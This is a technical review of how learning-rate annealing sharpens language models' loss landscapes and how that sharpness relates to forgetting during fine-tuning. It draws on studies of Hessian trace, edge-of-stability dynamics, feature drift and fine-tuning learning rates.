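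These results fit the river valley picture, but the shape of the loss curve alone is weak evidence for it. Belloni and colleagues describe a rival explanation from Schaipp and colleagues, who noticed that WSD loss curves closely resemble a standard bound for gradient descent on convex, or bowl-shaped, problems. That bound does not require a river valley. Belloni and colleagues checked a weak form of convexity along the training path and found that it held at nearly every point they sampled.

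Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep walls come from words that are hard to predict. They built a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. When a model has learned a city's distribution perfectly, the Hessian trace of that city's loss is $1-\sum_j P_j^2$, where $P_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$. A city with two names split 95% to 5% has a trace of 0.095, while a city with ten equally common names has a trace of 0.9. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences in this language, annealing helped more in cities with more varied names (rank correlation 0.39). A constant learning rate did slightly better where names were predictable. If ordinary text behaves the same way, much of the loss reduction from annealing comes from better probabilities for open-ended continuations, with little gain in factual knowledge.

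In the two-weight valley, however, the curvature is $\gamma$ everywhere, so annealing lowers the loss without changing the sharpness. The river valley model therefore explains why developers anneal, but it predicts an increase in sharpness only if the steepness of the walls varies from place to place.

### The edge of stability

Without noise, the distance from the river follows $x_{t+1}=(1-\eta\gamma)x_t$. It shrinks only if $|1-\eta\gamma|<1$, which means

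$$\gamma < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is a curvature of 200. With a curvature of 190, each step takes the model across the valley to a point 10% closer to the river. With a curvature of 210, each step takes it 10% farther away, so after 50 steps the distance has grown more than a hundredfold. In a model with many weights, the same condition applies along every eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue determines whether training is stable.

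On a true quadratic, a run above the threshold would diverge. Neural networks usually avoid this because their curvature changes as the weights move. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that sharpness tends to rise during training at a constant learning rate until it reaches about $2/\eta$, and then oscillates around that value. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this behavior the edge of stability in 2021.

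The oscillation can limit itself if the steepness of the valley walls varies. If the curvature is $\gamma(y)$, a model bouncing at distance $x$ from the river has an extra loss of $\gamma(y)x^2/2$. Part of each gradient descent step then moves the model toward values of $y$ where $\gamma$ is smaller. Wider bounces push the model more strongly toward these flatter regions, until the curvature falls below the threshold and the bounces shrink.

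Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises the sharpness threshold tenfold, so the model can enter regions that were too sharp before. For this reason, Watts and colleagues tested higher peak rates and shorter decay phases. A higher threshold allows sharpness to increase, but how much it increases depends on how strongly training drives the model toward sharper regions and how many steps remain.

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalues, fell steeply early in training in language models of 93 and 170 million parameters. When warmup was too short, the learning rate rose before the curvature had come down, which caused spikes and plateaus in the loss.

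### Adam and the stability threshold

Adam changes the threshold because it takes larger steps in weights whose recent gradients have been small. The relevant curvature is then the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, where $P$ is a diagonal matrix of recent gradient sizes. Kalra and colleagues derive the threshold as

$$\lambda_{\max}\!\left(P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}\right) = \left(\frac{2}{\eta}-w\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

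where $w$ is the weight decay setting and $\beta_1$ controls how long Adam averages past gradients. Yano and colleagues used $\beta_1=0.9$, a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$. With these settings the threshold is about 127,000 at the peak and 1.27 million when the rate has fallen to 10%. Weight decay makes almost no difference.

Preconditioned sharpness values can't be compared directly with the ordinary sharpness of the loss. If gradients shrink, the entries of the preconditioner $P$ shrink too, and preconditioned sharpness can rise while the Hessian stays the same. To show that annealing makes the loss itself sharper, researchers have to measure the Hessian or add noise to the weights and measure how much the loss rises.

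### Noisy gradients

Researchers first established the edge of stability for gradient descent on a fixed dataset. Language models train on a small batch at each step and usually see each text only once. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that the same dynamics occur in these models.

Noise can keep sharpness down even below the threshold. The average height above the river, $\eta s^2/(2(2-\eta\gamma))$, grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches $2/\eta$. At 90% of the threshold, it is already ten times its flat-valley value of $\eta s^2/4$, so sharpness raises a noisy run's average height substantially before the run becomes unstable.

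A weaker effect operates at low curvature as well. Suppose that the river has height $r(y)$ and the walls have curvature $\gamma(y)$. Averaged over the bouncing, and with noise of the same strength everywhere, the slope along the river is

$$r'(y) + \frac{\gamma'(y)}{2}V \approx \frac{d}{dy}\left[r(y)+\frac{\eta s^2}{4}\ln\gamma(y)\right]$$

Noisy training therefore moves as if the loss included a penalty on curvature, with a strength proportional to the learning rate. For example, suppose a wide stretch of river has height 0.01 and curvature 10, and a narrow stretch has height 0 and curvature 100. When $\eta s^2/4$ is 0.01, their penalized heights are 0.033 and 0.046, so training favors the wide stretch. Cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers these heights to 0.012 and 0.005, and training then favors the narrow stretch. In this account, annealing weakens the force that kept the model in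 wide parts of the valley.

Zhou and colleagues prove a more general version. Over a long enough run, the probability of ending in a given basin depends on the basin's lowest loss plus a penalty on the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. The penalty grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size, because larger batches average out more noise. Their proof assumes an extremely small learning rate and a particular form of noise. A short decay phase may also end well before these long-run probabilities apply.

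Their experiments support the idea that noise matters. They trained 170-million-parameter models at a constant rate for 20,480 steps, with batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Larger batches led to deeper, narrower basins. Since every run had the same number of steps, the model with the largest batches also trained on 16 times as much text as the one with the smallest, which could account for some of the difference.

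In a cleaner test, Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of reducing noise partway through training: lowering the learning rate and increasing the batch size. The loss curves were nearly identical whether they divided the learning rate by 16, multiplied the batch size by 16, or changed both by a factor of four. Dividing the rate by four alone gave a different curve. This is good evidence that the sudden drop in loss comes from reduced noise, as in the river valley model. They did not compare sharpness after lowering the rate with sharpness after increasing the batch size. That comparison would help explain why annealed models become sharper, because a larger batch reduces noise without moving the $2/\eta$ threshold.

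A model at a low learning rate also may not stay near the threshold. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports learning rate sweeps with several optimizers, with each run lasting 200,000 steps. Sharpness was strictly proportional to one over the effective learning rate only at the highest rates. Annealing ends at low rates, so cutting the rate tenfold will probably raise sharpness by much less than a factor of ten.

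### Sharpness during the decay phase

Four groups have measured sharpness as the learning rate falls, and all four found that sharpness increases. They used different measures, so the sizes of the increases are not comparable.

| Study | Models | Measure | Result | Separate constant-rate run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yano and colleagues | 1B, seven schedules | Hessian trace | About 2–3 times higher in annealed models | Yes |
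| Rofin and colleagues | Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B | Change in predictions under random noise | Flat at a constant rate, then a jump during decay | No |
| Belloni and colleagues | 160M language model and 334,000-parameter image network | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Rises during decay | No |
| Kalra and colleagues | GPT-style models at three learning rates | Largest eigenvalue, preconditioned for Adam | Near the threshold at a constant rate, then higher during decay | No |

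Yano and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian $H$ every 4,000 steps. They drew random vectors $z$ with entries of $+1$ or $-1$ and averaged $z^\top Hz$. The off-diagonal terms cancel on average, so the result approaches the trace without requiring the full Hessian. The trace climbed steadily under cosine and linear schedules and rose during the decay phase under WSD. The annealed models ended with about two to three times the trace of the constant-rate model, on both pretraining text and SFT data.

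That increase is much smaller than the increase in the stability threshold, $2/\eta$, which rises tenfold when the learning rate falls by 90% and without limit as it falls to zero. The threshold limits the largest eigenvalue, though, and the trace need not grow in proportion to that eigenvalue. Still, the result is no evidence that sharpness rises as fast as $2/\eta$ through the end of training.

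For larger models, Rofin and colleagues used a noise test, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to every weight and measuring how much the next-token predictions changed. Their metric was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over ten noise samples for each batch of text. In a model of 14 million parameters, where they could also compute the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the two measures followed each other closely through pretraining.

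In tests on public checkpoints from five models, sensitivity to noise grew as the learning rate fell. Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B are the most informative because both used WSD. Their sensitivity stayed flat through the long constant phase and jumped when the rate began to fall. If the number of training tokens were the main cause, sensitivity should have grown during the constant phase too. But these are production runs, so a change of data at the start of the decay could also have contributed to the jump.

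Belloni and colleagues also compared the main direction in which the weights moved during the last fifth of the constant phase with that during the first fifth of the decay phase. The early decay direction had higher curvature in both the language model and the image network. This fits the picture of a model that travels along a gentle river and then descends a steep wall. Seeing the pattern in both networks also suggests that it doesn't depend on language or on the transformer architecture.

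Kalra and colleagues developed critical sharpness, a measure that needs less compute. For the optimizer's next update, they search for the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which that update would raise the loss. Critical sharpness is $2/\eta_c$, and finding it usually takes five or six loss evaluations. In their small WSD runs, it rose during the decay phase along with the preconditioned eigenvalue. In OLMo 2 7B, it fell early, then rose through the rest of pretraining and mid-training. The OLMo result extends the finding to a large production model, but it doesn't separate the effect of annealing from that of additional training, because the learning rate was falling the whole time critical sharpness was rising.

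### Whether annealing causes the increase

Rofin and colleagues say their evidence is correlational, so they technically can't claim causality. They did try a controlled experiment. Starting from a SmolLM3 3B checkpoint at 3.8 million steps, they continued training for 2,000 steps in two runs. One kept the learning rate at $2\times10^{-4}$. The other kept it there for 1,000 steps and then lowered it linearly to zero over the next 1,000. They expected sharpness to rise only in the annealed run, but it followed similar curves in both and seemed to drift slightly downward.

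They suggest two reasons. The new training data came from a different collection than SmolLM3's original mix, which may have disturbed the model, and 2,000 steps of decay may have been too few. The change of data affected both runs, so it could have hidden a difference between them, but it is a less natural explanation for there being none. The short decay seems more important, because it lasted only 0.03% as many steps as the training before it, while WSD runs often spend 10% or more of their steps on decay.

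The result is still a reason not to assume that sharpness always rises as soon as the learning rate falls. In the river valley model, the weights can settle quickly down the steep walls but take much longer to drift into a narrower part of the valley, so the loss could drop well before sharpness increases. Loss curves for the two runs would help to check this, but Rofin and colleagues published only the sharpness estimates.

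The 1B comparison by Yano and colleagues is much stronger causal evidence, because only the schedule differed and the constant-rate model shows how the trace changes when training continues without annealing. Each schedule was run only once, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the trace was two to three times higher in all six annealed models than in the constant-rate model, which is hard to attribute to chance. Annealing very probably makes models of this size sharper, as measured by the Hessian trace. Experiments of the same kind are missing for larger models.

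### Sharpness and performance after SFT

It is harder to show that the extra sharpness accounts for the lower scores after SFT. Across the 1B models, Yano and colleagues found a correlation of −0.709 between the Hessian trace and the SFT average. Sharper models tended to score lower, which is consistent with their explanation.

The comparison includes seven schedules and therefore seven points. For a correlation $r$ between $n$ points, the usual test statistic is

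$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = -0.709\sqrt{\frac{5}{1-0.503}} \approx -2.25$$

With five degrees of freedom, this gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about one time in fourteen if there were no relationship. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.95 to +0.09, so the data are compatible with a very strong relationship or with none. Yano and colleagues note that the sample is small.

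The points also fall into two groups. The constant-rate model has a low trace and the best score, and the six annealed models all have a much higher trace. If we replace the measured traces with 0 for the constant-rate model and 1 for each annealed model, the correlation with the SFT scores is about −0.75, slightly stronger than with the measured traces. The trace therefore predicts the scores no better than knowing whether the model was annealed.

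Any other difference between the constant-rate model and the other six, such as the size of its weights or its higher SFT learning rate, could produce the same correlation. A more informative test would compare models with the same schedule but different sharpness. Testing many decay lengths, with several random seeds for each, would also help show whether small differences in sharpness predict small differences in score.

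### Rescaling the weights

An older objection to reading much into sharpness is that rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing what the network computes (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, 2017).

The simplest example is a model that multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, with the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The loss is zero whenever $ab=1$, and the Hessian trace there is $a^2+b^2$. The trace is 2 when $a=b=1$ and 100.01 when $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, although the two models give identical outputs. Large language models allow similar changes. In the Llama-style models of Yano and colleagues, doubling one weight matrix in a feed-forward block and halving the matrix that follows leaves the output unchanged.

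This is a serious problem for claims that a flat minimum is better in itself, because two identical functions must perform equally well on new data, however sharp their minima are. Kalra and colleagues note that experiments on whether flatter minima generalize better have also given mixed results.

The objection is weaker for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights. In the two-weight model, adding 0.01 to $b$ changes the product from 1 to 1.01 when $a=1$, and from 1 to 1.1 when $a=10$. The second change raises the loss a hundred times as much. The two models compute the same function before the update but respond differently to it, and sharpness captures that difference. The objection is weaker still with Adam, which tends to take steps of similar size in weights with large and small gradients and so doesn't automatically compensate for the rescaling.

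An extreme imbalance like that of 10 and 0.1 is unlikely in these experiments, because nobody rescaled the models by hand and each group compared checkpoints from one run or models trained with the same optimizer. Smaller differences are quite possible, because the learning rate and weight decay together affect how large the weights become. If annealed models have smaller weights, the same amount of noise is a larger disturbance relative to their size, and that alone will make the models look sharper.

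One way to check is to scale the noise added to each weight by that weight's size, which cancels the effect of rescaling. None of the four measures in the table includes this adjustment, so we can't tell how much of the twofold to threefold increase comes from a steeper loss and how much from a change in the size of the weights.

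## Why a sharper model forgets more

When fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, a short calculation shows how much sharpness adds to forgetting.

### The quadratic formula

Let $\theta$ be the pretrained weights, $\Delta$ the total change that fine-tuning makes to them, and $L$ the loss on pretraining text. A Taylor expansion around the pretrained weights gives

$$L(\theta+\Delta)=L(\theta)+\nabla L(\theta)^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta+\text{higher-order terms}$$

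Watts and colleagues drop the gradient term because long pretraining should leave the gradient close to zero. They also drop the higher-order terms, on the assumption that fine-tuning stays close to the base model. What remains is the forgetting:

$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta\;=\;\tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa(\Delta;H)$$

Forgetting is therefore about half the squared distance that the weights move, times the curvature $\kappa$ in the direction they move.

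Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10. The pretraining loss rises by $\tfrac12\times0.01\times10=0.05$. If the curvature triples to 30, the same update raises the loss by 0.15. To keep the increase at 0.05, the distance has to shrink by a factor of $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, to 0.058.

The annealed 1B models of Yano and colleagues had two to three times the Hessian trace of the constant-rate model. If curvature in the fine-tuning direction rose by the same factor, the annealed models would forget the same amount after moving only about 60% to 70% as far. That assumption is far from certain, because the trace sums curvature over every direction, while fine-tuning moves the weights in only one. Nobody knows that direction during pretraining, and Watts and colleagues acknowledge that lowering overall curvature may not lower it in that direction.

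The assumption about the gradient is also safer for an annealed model than for a constant-rate one. In the river valley picture, a constant-rate model is partway up the walls, where the gradient is not zero. Fine-tuning usually ends with a low learning rate, which might let such a model move slightly down toward the valley floor. This would lower its pretraining loss and offset some of the forgetting. The formula leaves this effect out, so its estimate of the difference between annealed and unannealed models could be wrong even if the Hessian were known exactly.

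### Checking the formula on 60-million-parameter models

Watts and colleagues tested the formula on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on StarCoder. For each run, they used the actual change in the weights to predict the pretraining loss, then compared the prediction with the measured loss. The runs covered five pretraining lengths from 12 to 192 billion tokens, a wide range of fine-tuning learning rates, and base models trained with either AdamW or sharpness-aware training.

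The formula usually overestimated the damage. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates, but the overestimate grew at higher ones. It also became less accurate as pretraining got longer, and it fit AdamW models worse than those from sharpness-aware training. Among AdamW models trained on 192 billion tokens, it fit best for those with the highest peak pretraining learning rates.

An overestimate means that the loss rises more slowly than a parabola once the weights have moved some distance. Some leveling off is expected because a parabola rises without limit, whereas a model that guesses uniformly among the roughly 100,000 tokens in this vocabulary has a loss of only about 11.5. The formula is therefore best read as a rough upper bound. Tripling the curvature triples that bound, but the actual damage from a large update may rise by less. The formula is least accurate after long pretraining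 and at high fine-tuning learning rates, where forgetting is worst.

Watts and colleagues also measured the curvature in the fine-tuning direction, using a fine-tuning learning rate of $4\times10^{-4}$. The curvature fell steadily as the peak pretraining learning rate rose, which is good evidence that the curvature relevant to forgetting depends on how the base model was trained. They attribute the reduced forgetting to this flattening rather than to smaller fine-tuning updates. However, they plot only the curvature, not how far fine-tuning moved the weights, which could also have changed.

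They show no such measurement for decay phases of different lengths, but they do show that shorter decay phases made the models less sensitive to random noise in the weights. They scaled the noise to the overall size of each layer's weights, so a difference in weight size alone can't explain that result. It remains to be shown whether a shorter decay phase also lowers the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning takes.

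### More forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss

The distance and direction in the formula depend on the fine-tuning recipe, above all on its learning rate. Rofin and colleagues found that four 1-billion-parameter models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) forgot more at higher learning rates when compared at equal SFT training loss. They trained the models on the preferred replies in the Anthropic-HH dialogues, with 20 steps of warmup and then a constant rate until the validation loss stopped improving or the run reached 30,000 steps.

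Comparing runs at the same loss matters because a model learns faster at a high learning rate. After the same number of steps, it might have forgotten more only because it had learned more.

The result has some limits. Equal training loss does not guarantee equally good answers to new prompts, and Rofin and colleagues say they can't recommend how to balance forgetting against performance on the new task. On the Tülu 3 data, general ability dropped quickly at the start and then barely changed as the training loss fell.

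The six ability tests that Rofin and colleagues used were also all multiple-choice, so they may understate how much the models forgot. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reports that most of the forgetting in its experiments showed up in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, worked mathematics or a refusal, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable.

*Tune for Retention* reports no noticeable difference in how far the weights moved between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. It measured the change with three norms, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the weights. This result counts against the simplest explanation for the forgetting, which is that high learning rates move the weights farther.

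The quadratic formula allows for this, because two updates of equal length can point in different directions. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one steep direction and 1 in all the others. An update of length 0.1 with 1% of its squared length in the steep direction raises the loss by about 0.055. An update of the same length with 10% in that direction raises it by about 0.50, roughly nine times as much. This difference can't be detected by measuring total distance, but it might be detected by measuring what changes inside the model.

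### Feature drift

Rofin and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on text, collected the activations at a given layer, and found the $k$ directions along which each model's activations varied most. If fine-tuning doesn't change the model's internal features, the two sets of directions should span the same space.

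The mean principal angle measures how far apart those spaces are:

$$\text{MPA}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(Q_{\text{base}}\,Q_{\text{FT}}^\top\right)$$

The rows of $Q_{\text{base}}$ and $Q_{\text{FT}}$ are the main directions of the two models' activations, and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of their product. Suppose the base model's activations vary mostly within a plane, and fine-tuning tilts that plane by 30 degrees around one of its axes. One angle is 0 degrees and the other is 30, so their mean is 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians.

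Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of more interpretable features, provided a check. In Gemma 3, the change in those features correlated almost perfectly with the mean principal angle.

At every level of SFT loss, higher fine-tuning learning rates produced larger angles. To find out why, Rofin and colleagues looked at individual steps within the first 100 of fine-tuning OLMo 1. They moved gradually from the weights before each step to the weights after it, recording the loss and the angle along the way. On average, the angle grew in proportion to the distance moved, while the loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly.

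For a step of size $s$, this pattern looks like

$$\text{drift}\approx c\,s,\qquad \text{loss reduction}\approx g\,s-\tfrac12\,h\,s^2$$

where $g$ is the initial slope of the SFT loss, $h$ its curvature along the step, and $c$ the rotation per unit of distance. The drift paid for each unit of improvement is then

$$\frac{\text{drift}}{\text{loss reduction}}\approx\frac{c}{g-\tfrac12\,h\,s}$$

With $g=h=1$, a step of 0.1 causes $1.05c$ of drift per unit of improvement, and a step of 1 causes $2c$. Rofin and colleagues conclude that a high learning rate accumulates more drift in reaching the same loss.

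This argument also assumes that large steps waste some of their movement, for instance by overshooting. Otherwise they do no extra harm, because on a smooth slope ten small steps in the same direction end exactly where one large step does, with the same loss and the same drift. Take the loss $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and a start at $x=0$. The loss is 0.125 at both $x=0.5$ and $x=1.5$, but a model that overshoots to 1.5 has moved three times as far. Steep directions cause overshooting, and random differences between batches add to it.

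Much of the difference in drift between high and low learning rates appeared in the first few steps. *Tune for Retention* also reports that catastrophic forgetting starts early, so stopping sooner would not prevent it. A longer warmup might help, but Rofin and colleagues used the same short warmup throughout and so did not test this.

### A sharper start acts like a larger fine-tuning rate

The ratio above depends on the step size and the curvature only through their product $hs$, so tripling the curvature raises the drift per unit of improvement as much as tripling the step size.

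Rofin and colleagues found much the same in practice when they fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining at a fixed learning rate. The later checkpoints were sharper, and steps from them overshot more often, just as steps at a higher rate did. The angle also grew faster per unit of distance from the later checkpoints, which the product $hs$ doesn't explain. These checkpoints had also been trained on more text, so sharpness may not account for the whole difference.

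Here $h$ is the curvature of the SFT loss, while $H$ in the forgetting formula is the curvature of the pretraining loss. An annealed model could be sharp on only one of the two kinds of text, but the annealed models of Yano and colleagues were sharper on both. Such a model is more likely to overshoot while learning the new task, and its pretraining loss also rises more for each unit of distance its weights move.

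Because of the $2/\eta$ threshold, tripling the sharpness cuts the highest stable learning rate to a third. This is a larger correction than the forgetting formula gives, since keeping the forgetting constant only required moving 1.7 times less far. The sweep by Yano and colleagues was too coarse to distinguish the two corrections, because the rates they selected are about a factor of three apart. The best SFT rate for their constant-rate 1B model was three times that of the annealed ones, which is consistent with the stability limit but could also reflect this spacing.

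### A model small enough to inspect

Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a diagonal network, a model simple enough to show what happens to every feature. It multiplies each of 100 inputs by a coefficient and adds up the results. Each coefficient is the product of two trainable weights, $u_i v_i$, which makes the model train more like a deep network than like ordinary linear regression.

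The pretrained model uses inputs 23 to 66, and the new task depends on inputs 0 to 45, so only the old features on inputs 23 to 45 are useful for the new task. There are fewer training examples than inputs, so many sets of coefficients fit the new data perfectly.

Rofin and colleagues trained the model on the new task with small or large steps until the training loss was close to zero. The model stayed close to its pretrained coefficients with small steps, but with large steps it lost much of the weight on the old features that the new task didn't need.

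Part of the reason lies in the shape of this loss. When the model fits the data perfectly, the Hessian trace is

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2\,(u_i^2+v_i^2)$$

where $x_i$ holds the values of input $i$ across the training examples. Smaller weights make the minimum flatter, and noisy training with large steps favors flat minima. The weights easiest to shrink are those that the new data don't need.

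They also compared two runs that used the same step size but started at different levels of sharpness, as measured by the trace. The run that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more. This matches their account of language models, though two runs are more an illustration than a test of it.

In this model, however, some forgetting is correct. The true solution to the new task gives no weight to inputs 46 to 66, so dropping them should improve predictions on new examples. A new task rarely makes a language model's earlier knowledge wrong in this way. For example, facts about geography remain true when a model learns to write code.

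### When a smaller fine-tuning rate is enough

This suggests that an annealed model may need a smaller fine-tuning learning rate than an unannealed one. If a smaller rate preserved the old abilities without hurting performance on the new task, developers could anneal as usual and fine-tune at that rate.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the most encouraging evidence in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They fine-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 clinical calculation problems with worked solutions. For each run, they kept the checkpoint that did best on MedCalc and tested its general ability on instruction following, school mathematics and programming. The table gives scores in percent at two learning rates.

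| Model | MedCalc, rate $10^{-6}$ | MedCalc, rate $5\times10^{-6}$ | General, rate $10^{-6}$ | General, rate $5\times10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, the smaller learning rate lowered the medical score by 2.4 points and preserved 31 points of general ability. Most developers would accept that trade. The 5-point loss for Qwen2.5-3B is harder to dismiss, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap on the new task is not always negligible. They lacked the resources to test larger models.

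*Tune for Retention* trained a 7-billion-parameter model to call software tools. Using a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered its score on the new task by only 1.03 points and preserved 9.27 points of earlier ability. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same general pattern.

The safe learning rate also depends on the training data. When Lin and colleagues trained models to classify shopping results using only the correct labels, a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ did about as well as $10^{-6}$. When the training answers also included written reasoning, the smaller rate was clearly better. They attribute this to "hard" tokens, which the model initially gives a low probability. Reasoning contains more of these tokens, and each one produces a large update.

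To test that idea, they reduced the weight of hard tokens in the loss. At the higher learning rate, this raised the MedCalc models' average general score from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered their medical score from 55.8 to 54.2. Hard tokens seem to cause a good part of the damage, but reducing their weight recovered less than lowering the learning rate did.

Lin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on forgetting. In simplified form, for a gain $G$ on the new task and an effective step size $\lambda$,

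$$\text{forgetting}\le k_1G+k_2G^2\lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. However small the steps, the limit never falls below $k_1G$. The derivation replaces real fine-tuning with a simplified update to the model's probabilities, and it gives a ceiling, so actual forgetting could be much lower. Still, it fits the picture of overshooting: small steps avoid wasted movement, but the model has to move some distance to learn anything.

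The experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* show the same diminishing returns. When 6-million-parameter models were trained to a fixed loss on Spanish text, lower learning rates reduced the forgetting of English only up to a point. Past that point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

A smaller rate can therefore reduce how much the model learns unless the developer also trains for longer. *Tune for Retention* reports that adding a third pass over the data at a low rate didn't fully match the gains from two passes at a higher rate. Matching them may take much more than one extra pass.

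Too little fine-tuning can hurt general ability. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base was fine-tuned on worked reasoning. One pass at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 64.2 to 54.3, and one pass at $10^{-5}$ lowered it to 40.5. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score rose from 61.8 to 69.3 at the higher rate but fell to 58.6 at the lower one. A second pass at the lower rate raised MMLU-Pro to 69.4 but left IFEval at 41.6. The first pass at the lower rate may have left the model with a half-learned way of answering, but that would not explain why the second pass fixed only the MMLU-Pro score.

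Some tasks require a larger change to the model. In *Tune for Retention*, fine-tuning on chemistry questions gained 34.6 points with 1.4 points of forgetting. On bar exam questions, the best run with no more than 2 points of forgetting gained only 7.3 points. The run with the highest gain improved by 23.3 points, with 9.9 points of forgetting. The sweep already included smaller learning rates, so choosing one would not have avoided this tradeoff.

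A model can also forget because it has limited capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a 6-million-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens (about 17,000 per parameter), that could not predict both English and Spanish well at the same time. Learning one meant losing some of the other at any learning rate. When the model had spare capacity, adding text it had generated before fine-tuning to the fine-tuning data allowed high learning rates with little forgetting. Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the differences between schedules, because Yano and colleagues compared models of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

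None of these studies of fine-tuning rates compared annealed base models with unannealed ones, so they don't show whether a smaller rate removes the extra forgetting caused by annealing. The best evidence is the frontier comparison by Watts and colleagues, in which shorter decay phases helped even when the fine-tuning rate was tuned for each model. At its best rate, an annealed model may no longer overshoot, but it still has to move far enough to learn the task. If its curvature in that direction is three times as high as the unannealed model's, it forgets no more than that model only if it can learn the same task by moving a distance 1.7 times smaller.

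## Weight size and how far a fine-tuning step moves the model

Weight size is a reason to expect a model to resist fine-tuning if its learning rate came down late or not at all. A high learning rate held for a long time produces large weights, and the larger the weights, the less a fine-tuning step of a given size changes what the model computes. Sharpness, by contrast, is a reason to expect an annealed model to be brittle.

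### Layers that ignore the size of their weights

Language models repeatedly rescale the signals that pass between their layers. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a list of $d$ numbers by its root mean square:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h)=\frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}h_i^2}}$$

A learned gain then multiplies each entry. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and normalization comes next. Multiplying every weight by a positive number $c$ makes the top and the bottom of the fraction $c$ times larger, so

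$$\mathrm{Norm}(cWx)=\mathrm{Norm}(Wx)$$

The layer is scale invariant, meaning that its output depends on the direction of its weights but not on their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

The norm of the weights affects training. If the weights have a norm of 10, an update of length 0.1 at right angles to them turns them by 0.57 degrees. If the norm is 20, the same update turns them by only 0.29 degrees. Adam's updates stay about the same length because Adam divides each gradient by its recent size. Doubling the norm therefore halves the change in direction per step, and the learning rate must double to restore it.

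The effect is stronger under plain gradient descent. Differentiating $L(cW)=L(W)$ gives $\nabla L(cW)=\nabla L(W)/c$, so doubling the weights also halves the gradient, and a step rotates the weights by a quarter as much.

Differentiating a second time shows that the Hessian shrinks by a factor of $c^2$, so doubling the weights quarters the sharpness without changing the model's outputs. The larger weights make the model both look flat and change slowly.

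If we fine-tune both copies of such a model with Adam at the same learning rate, the doubled weights change direction half as much per step. At first, that copy learns about half as much, and by the quadratic forgetting formula it forgets about a quarter as much. If we double its learning rate, the two copies behave identically. Weight size alone therefore changes which fine-tuning rate is best but not how good the result can be, whereas a real change in the shape of the loss can change both.

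### The Marin 8B model

The Marin project ran into this kind of problem by accident. It trained its 8-billion-parameter model at a peak learning rate of $10^{-3}$, and later $1.7\times10^{-3}$, while OLMo 2 7B used $3\times10^{-4}$. After 3.8 trillion tokens, the team lowered the rate to $1.7\times10^{-4}$ over another trillion tokens. The resulting base model seemed fine, scoring 65.3 on MMLU compared with 63.9 for OLMo 2 7B.

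After SFT, however, the Marin model was bad at following instructions, although the same recipe worked for the OLMo and Llama 3 base models. When Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B were fine-tuned, their loss dropped abruptly each time the SFT data repeated, presumably because they had memorized some of it. The Marin model's loss didn't drop this way.

The Marin team fixed many of the problems by raising the SFT learning rate well above the usual value, according to its write-up of Experiment 950. It also fixed some bugs in the chat formatting, so the learning rate may not account for all of the improvement. The team had noticed that its model's weights were much larger than those of Llama and OLMo 2, and suspected that the learning rate schedule was the cause.

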